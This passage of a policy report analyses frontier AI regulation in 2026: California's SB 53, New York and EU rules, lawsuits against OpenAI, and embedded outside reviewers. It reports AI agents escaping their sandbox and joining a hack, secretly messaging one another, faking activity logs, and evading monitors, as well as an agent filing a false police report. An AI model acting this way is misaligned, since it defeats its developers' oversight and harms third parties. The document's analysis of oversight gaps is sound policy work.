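Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but that someone else should have made it, because OpenAI's rivals have strong incentives to release models that fail similar tests. Pachocki, who partly agrees, had already called for the companies' voluntary frameworks to become compulsory and be enforced by outside auditors and government agencies, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

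### Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

It is hard to tell from the available figures how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. This figure measures effort, much of which may produce nothing useful, although Kahn describes it as more than three days of research output. Even among successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, more than half needed a person to step in at least once. Doubling the rate of progress is one of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold, and a company could triple the number of agents it runs without coming close to that.

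Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy had two alternative conditions for a delay, a clear lead or more careful rivals. Neither seemed to hold, because OpenAI was level or close behind and was struggling with its own safeguards.

Anthropic's 2025 policy would have led to a very different result. It required any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress to have, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing it. Anthropic doubts that any company can provide such security alone, so it would have had to hold back the model, use the clause about competitors, or argue that the model hadn't reached the threshold.

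So there is no delay to explain in this case, and the declaration imposed little burden. The threshold didn't require the short delays that Anthropic has adopted as part of Amodei's wider proposal to slow the industry down.

Later in November, researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely and that managers were putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Their managers answer that safety itself requires speed. Pachocki wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, but also that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Kahn calls this argument circular because it proposes more powerful AI as the remedy for powerful AI.

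## Laws and outside reviewers that check company frameworks, from 2025

Before 2026, no AI-specific law in the United States required companies to follow their own safety frameworks. California introduced this requirement with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though SB 53 doesn't require it.

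### What SB 53 requires

Under California's law, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is well above the EU threshold but well below California's.

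AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the text of the law, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control.

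The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. It doesn't have to meet any particular standard, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) noted shortly before the bill passed. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which is probably enough to comply with the requirement on outside assessors.

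Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new model. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models. They must not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or the responsible people inside the company, but this protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists.

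The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A fine of that size is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed both provisions to satisfy opponents.

Each developer chooses its own minimum, *m*, on the scale of care used earlier, and the state can fine it for falling short. A developer that promises level 8 and delivers 7 breaks the law, while one that promises 3 and delivers 3 complies, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less. A developer can also lower its minimum later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

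### New York, Illinois and the EU code

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports as three elements common to the California, New York and Illinois laws. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most Californian cases. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. In September 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's legislators had largely kept their stiff fines, while California's had weakened key provisions. The New York governor's later amendments cut the state's maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

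The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more detailed. A company can sign it to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and they usually have to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show another way of meeting them. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large developer risks a much larger fine under the EU's law than under California's.

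### An attack that nobody had to report

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first big test of California's definition of a critical safety incident.

| Reportable incident under SB 53 | Did the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, causing injury or death | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No, the damage was far too small |
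| A developer loses control of a model, causing injury or death | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law's clause on deception makes his conclusion less obvious. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

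In a report published after the hearing, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 700 agents joined the attack. The state could still reasonably conclude that none of this showed a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage, but it would need to argue for that conclusion.

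The public would have learned little even from a report filed under the law, because developers send these reports to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the office publishes only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. People learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now says California should have passed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and Wiener believes it would have covered the attack. Its reporting rules probably would have, because they counted serious failures of a developer's controls even if nobody was hurt, provided the failures demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is less clear that a yearly audit would have found the previously unknown flaw the agents used to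 get out.

Wiener's view of SB 53 seems to have changed as more came out. In July he told KQED he still thought the law was strong. He was also running for Congress, so he had a reason to remind voters that he had seen the danger early.

Defenders of a narrow law say that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that acting too early could entrench bad policies, while acting too late could leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check it. AEI similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

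A broad reporting rule would also have drawbacks. In its case against OpenAI, the state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If every company had to report every escape by its models, a small office could struggle to pick out the important ones. The Office of Emergency Services says SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

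This is a good argument for leaving out minor escapes, but a law intended to gather evidence should have covered the best-known incident of its first year. Ziosi's report itself says California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024 doesn't support the defence either. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, but SB 53 also applies only above a very high compute threshold.

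In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That wording would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not a separate OpenAI incident that summer, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

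### Lawsuits under older laws

No penalties under SB 53 seem to have been made public as of early December 2026. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

California has also used other laws against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records a subpoena in late September. Bonta sued on 16 November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, an old doctrine that governments have used against polluters. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, though the law on unfair practices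 lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to run its tests under strict control, and that it missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that the state wants money and a court order against such risky testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it was cooperating with the attorney general's office. The state disputes that it cooperated. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

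Four non-profits had sued days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and lists incidents such as an AI agent's false report to Philadelphia police. The groups couldn't have sued for SB 53's fines, because only the attorney general can seek them.

Neither case seems to have produced a ruling yet. If the state wins, a general law more than a century older than the technology will have constrained testing more than the law written for frontier AI. The general law would also apply after the harm, and companies would have to infer from a judgment about one incident how to avoid the next.

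### Two documents for the same risks

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote one document to comply with the law and kept a separate, fuller safety policy. OpenAI's compliance document is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. OpenAI says it meets "baseline legal requirements" in California and serves as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its fuller policy, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach, including where it goes beyond the law. The table compares the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework.

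| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes harm above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Cyberattacks, top level | Critical | Tier 3, defined in almost the same words |
| Biological weapons | High if it helps novices make known ones, Critical if it helps experts make new ones | Tiers 2 and 3, defined in much the same way |
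| Manipulating people | Not a tracked category | Covered, but without tiers so far |
| Loss of control | Not a tracked category, though AI self-improvement is | Three tiers, which OpenAI mostly calls exploratory |
| Releasing a model | Needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Much the same condition |
| Developing a model | Must stop at Critical until OpenAI has worked out adequate safeguards | May continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable |
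| Careless rivals | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | No such clause |

The legal document is stricter in some respects. It covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and it has no clause about careless rivals. But the promise to stop developing a Critical model appears only in the voluntary policy. OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026 because of that promise. If the company had ignored it, the attorney general would have struggled to show a breach of the framework that SB 53 covers.

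OpenAI may not have fully followed the legal document either. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI published no risk tiers for its three major releases between June and September 2026, including Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had rated those models under the Preparedness Framework instead. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

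A reader can work out one missing tier, since Astra's Critical rating for cyberattacks corresponds to Tier 3. But the voluntary ratings have no equivalent for loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 there if, among other things, it can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, and OpenAI admitted that Astra sometimes evaded monitors when told to. If OpenAI had published the tier, outsiders could have disputed it, but the release might not have changed, because the document doesn't tie particular safeguards to any tier.

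If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI took more care over its voluntary policy than over the one it was legally required to follow. A ceiling effect would produce the opposite pattern. OpenAI also kept using the voluntary policy after the law took effect.

The timing of the legal document looks suspicious, however. The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February, over its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex, and based that complaint on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rejected the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Three months later, it published a different document and named it as the framework that SB 53 covers. OpenAI had ordinary reasons to do this, since California and the EU use definitions that its own policy doesn't, but the change also made a similar complaint harder to bring.

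Anthropic made the same split in December 2025, when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Two months later it dropped the implied promise to pause from its voluntary policy. SB 53 probably wouldn't have prevented this even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, because the law would only have required Anthropic to publish the change and a justification, which it did anyway.

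So the split has probably helped keep the legal minimum from capping what these companies do, but it has also left the state largely unable to enforce some of their strongest promises. The state still has some power over them because SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company could therefore be fined for claiming a safeguard that didn't exist, but not for openly dropping a promise.

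A legislature that wants a developer to stop work at some level of danger would do better to write that condition into law than to make every published promise legally binding. If every promise were binding, companies would publish fewer of them.

### What outside reviewers can do

On 20 October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe caused by its models' misalignment was low. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. METR agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident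 that the same methods would detect an increase in the risk.

Some of METR's doubts came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. These examples suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, which is a good argument for giving reviewers inside access.

Days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

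| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Its own reports, which Anthropic can't veto but can redact narrowly | No |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Less than METR | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | No |
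| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Events from 26 June to 13 July 2026 | One report, on agreed questions | No |

A company's right to redact can greatly weaken outside review. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which may be true. METR could still publish its conclusion, but readers had to take it largely on trust, which outside review is meant to avoid.

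Scope can limit a reviewer even more than redaction. OpenAI had seen models leaving their test environment in late May, but the 18 days it opened to METR and Redwood began a month later. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report explained the agents' actions but left out most of the managers'. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but hadn't discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

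Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less authority. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and the most it can do is publish something embarrassing or leave. The auditors that companies must hire under the White House accord have no power over releases either.

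Even so, these reviews are a clear improvement on self-assessment. METR has said publicly that Anthropic's safety case is inadequate, which Anthropic was never likely to say in its own report. However, no review is yet known to have delayed or changed a release.

### Who could stop a system?

Britain has well-regarded government testers but no law on frontier AI. On 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth*. California has a law but also has many of the same gaps.

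| Gap named by the MPs | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | A definition of catastrophe, but developers set their own thresholds |
| Legal power to get access to models | None |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Not required |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Developers describe their approach to internal risks and send the state summaries |
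| Safety evidence before release | A published summary by the day of release |
| Compulsory incident reports | Four narrow kinds |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | None |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | None specific to them |
| Liability and redress | Fines paid to the state, with no compensation for victims |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on these risks |

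The committee points out that the UK's AI Security Institute isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. That cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if it disagrees with the developer. With Astra, for example, the institute published its worrying results only after the release and had no power to act on them.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, but it doesn't appear to have done so yet.

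Developers have several arguments against letting officials stop a model. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, saying the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should be federal. Anthropic at first objected to enforcement before any harm had happened. It argued that the science was too new for officials to prescribe precautions, and that the law should instead hold companies responsible for disasters they failed to prevent.

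Liability works badly for the largest risks, because a company can't pay for catastrophic damage that exceeds its assets. The argument that the science is immature is stronger, since an official would have had to choose between OpenAI's encouraging tests of Astra and the UK institute's worrying ones. But OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty when it cancelled GPT-6.1, and the cancellation caused only a short delay.

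Competition is a harder objection to answer in a country like Britain. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most leading models. If the UK blocked one of these models, British companies would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own software, while attackers elsewhere might still have it. An order to withdraw a model would achieve very little once its developer had published the weights. The objection is weaker in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based and a state order could apply to the training itself.

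Some developers have also moved, since Pachocki and Amodei have both called for binding rules.

Giving a regulator the power to delay releases would avoid some of these problems. For example, it could hold a release for 30 days when its testers and the developer disagree. That might have been long enough for Astra, since the UK institute published its results less than a month after the release. The testers would also need a legal right to see the model, because a developer that expected a delay would have a good reason to stop sharing its models voluntarily.
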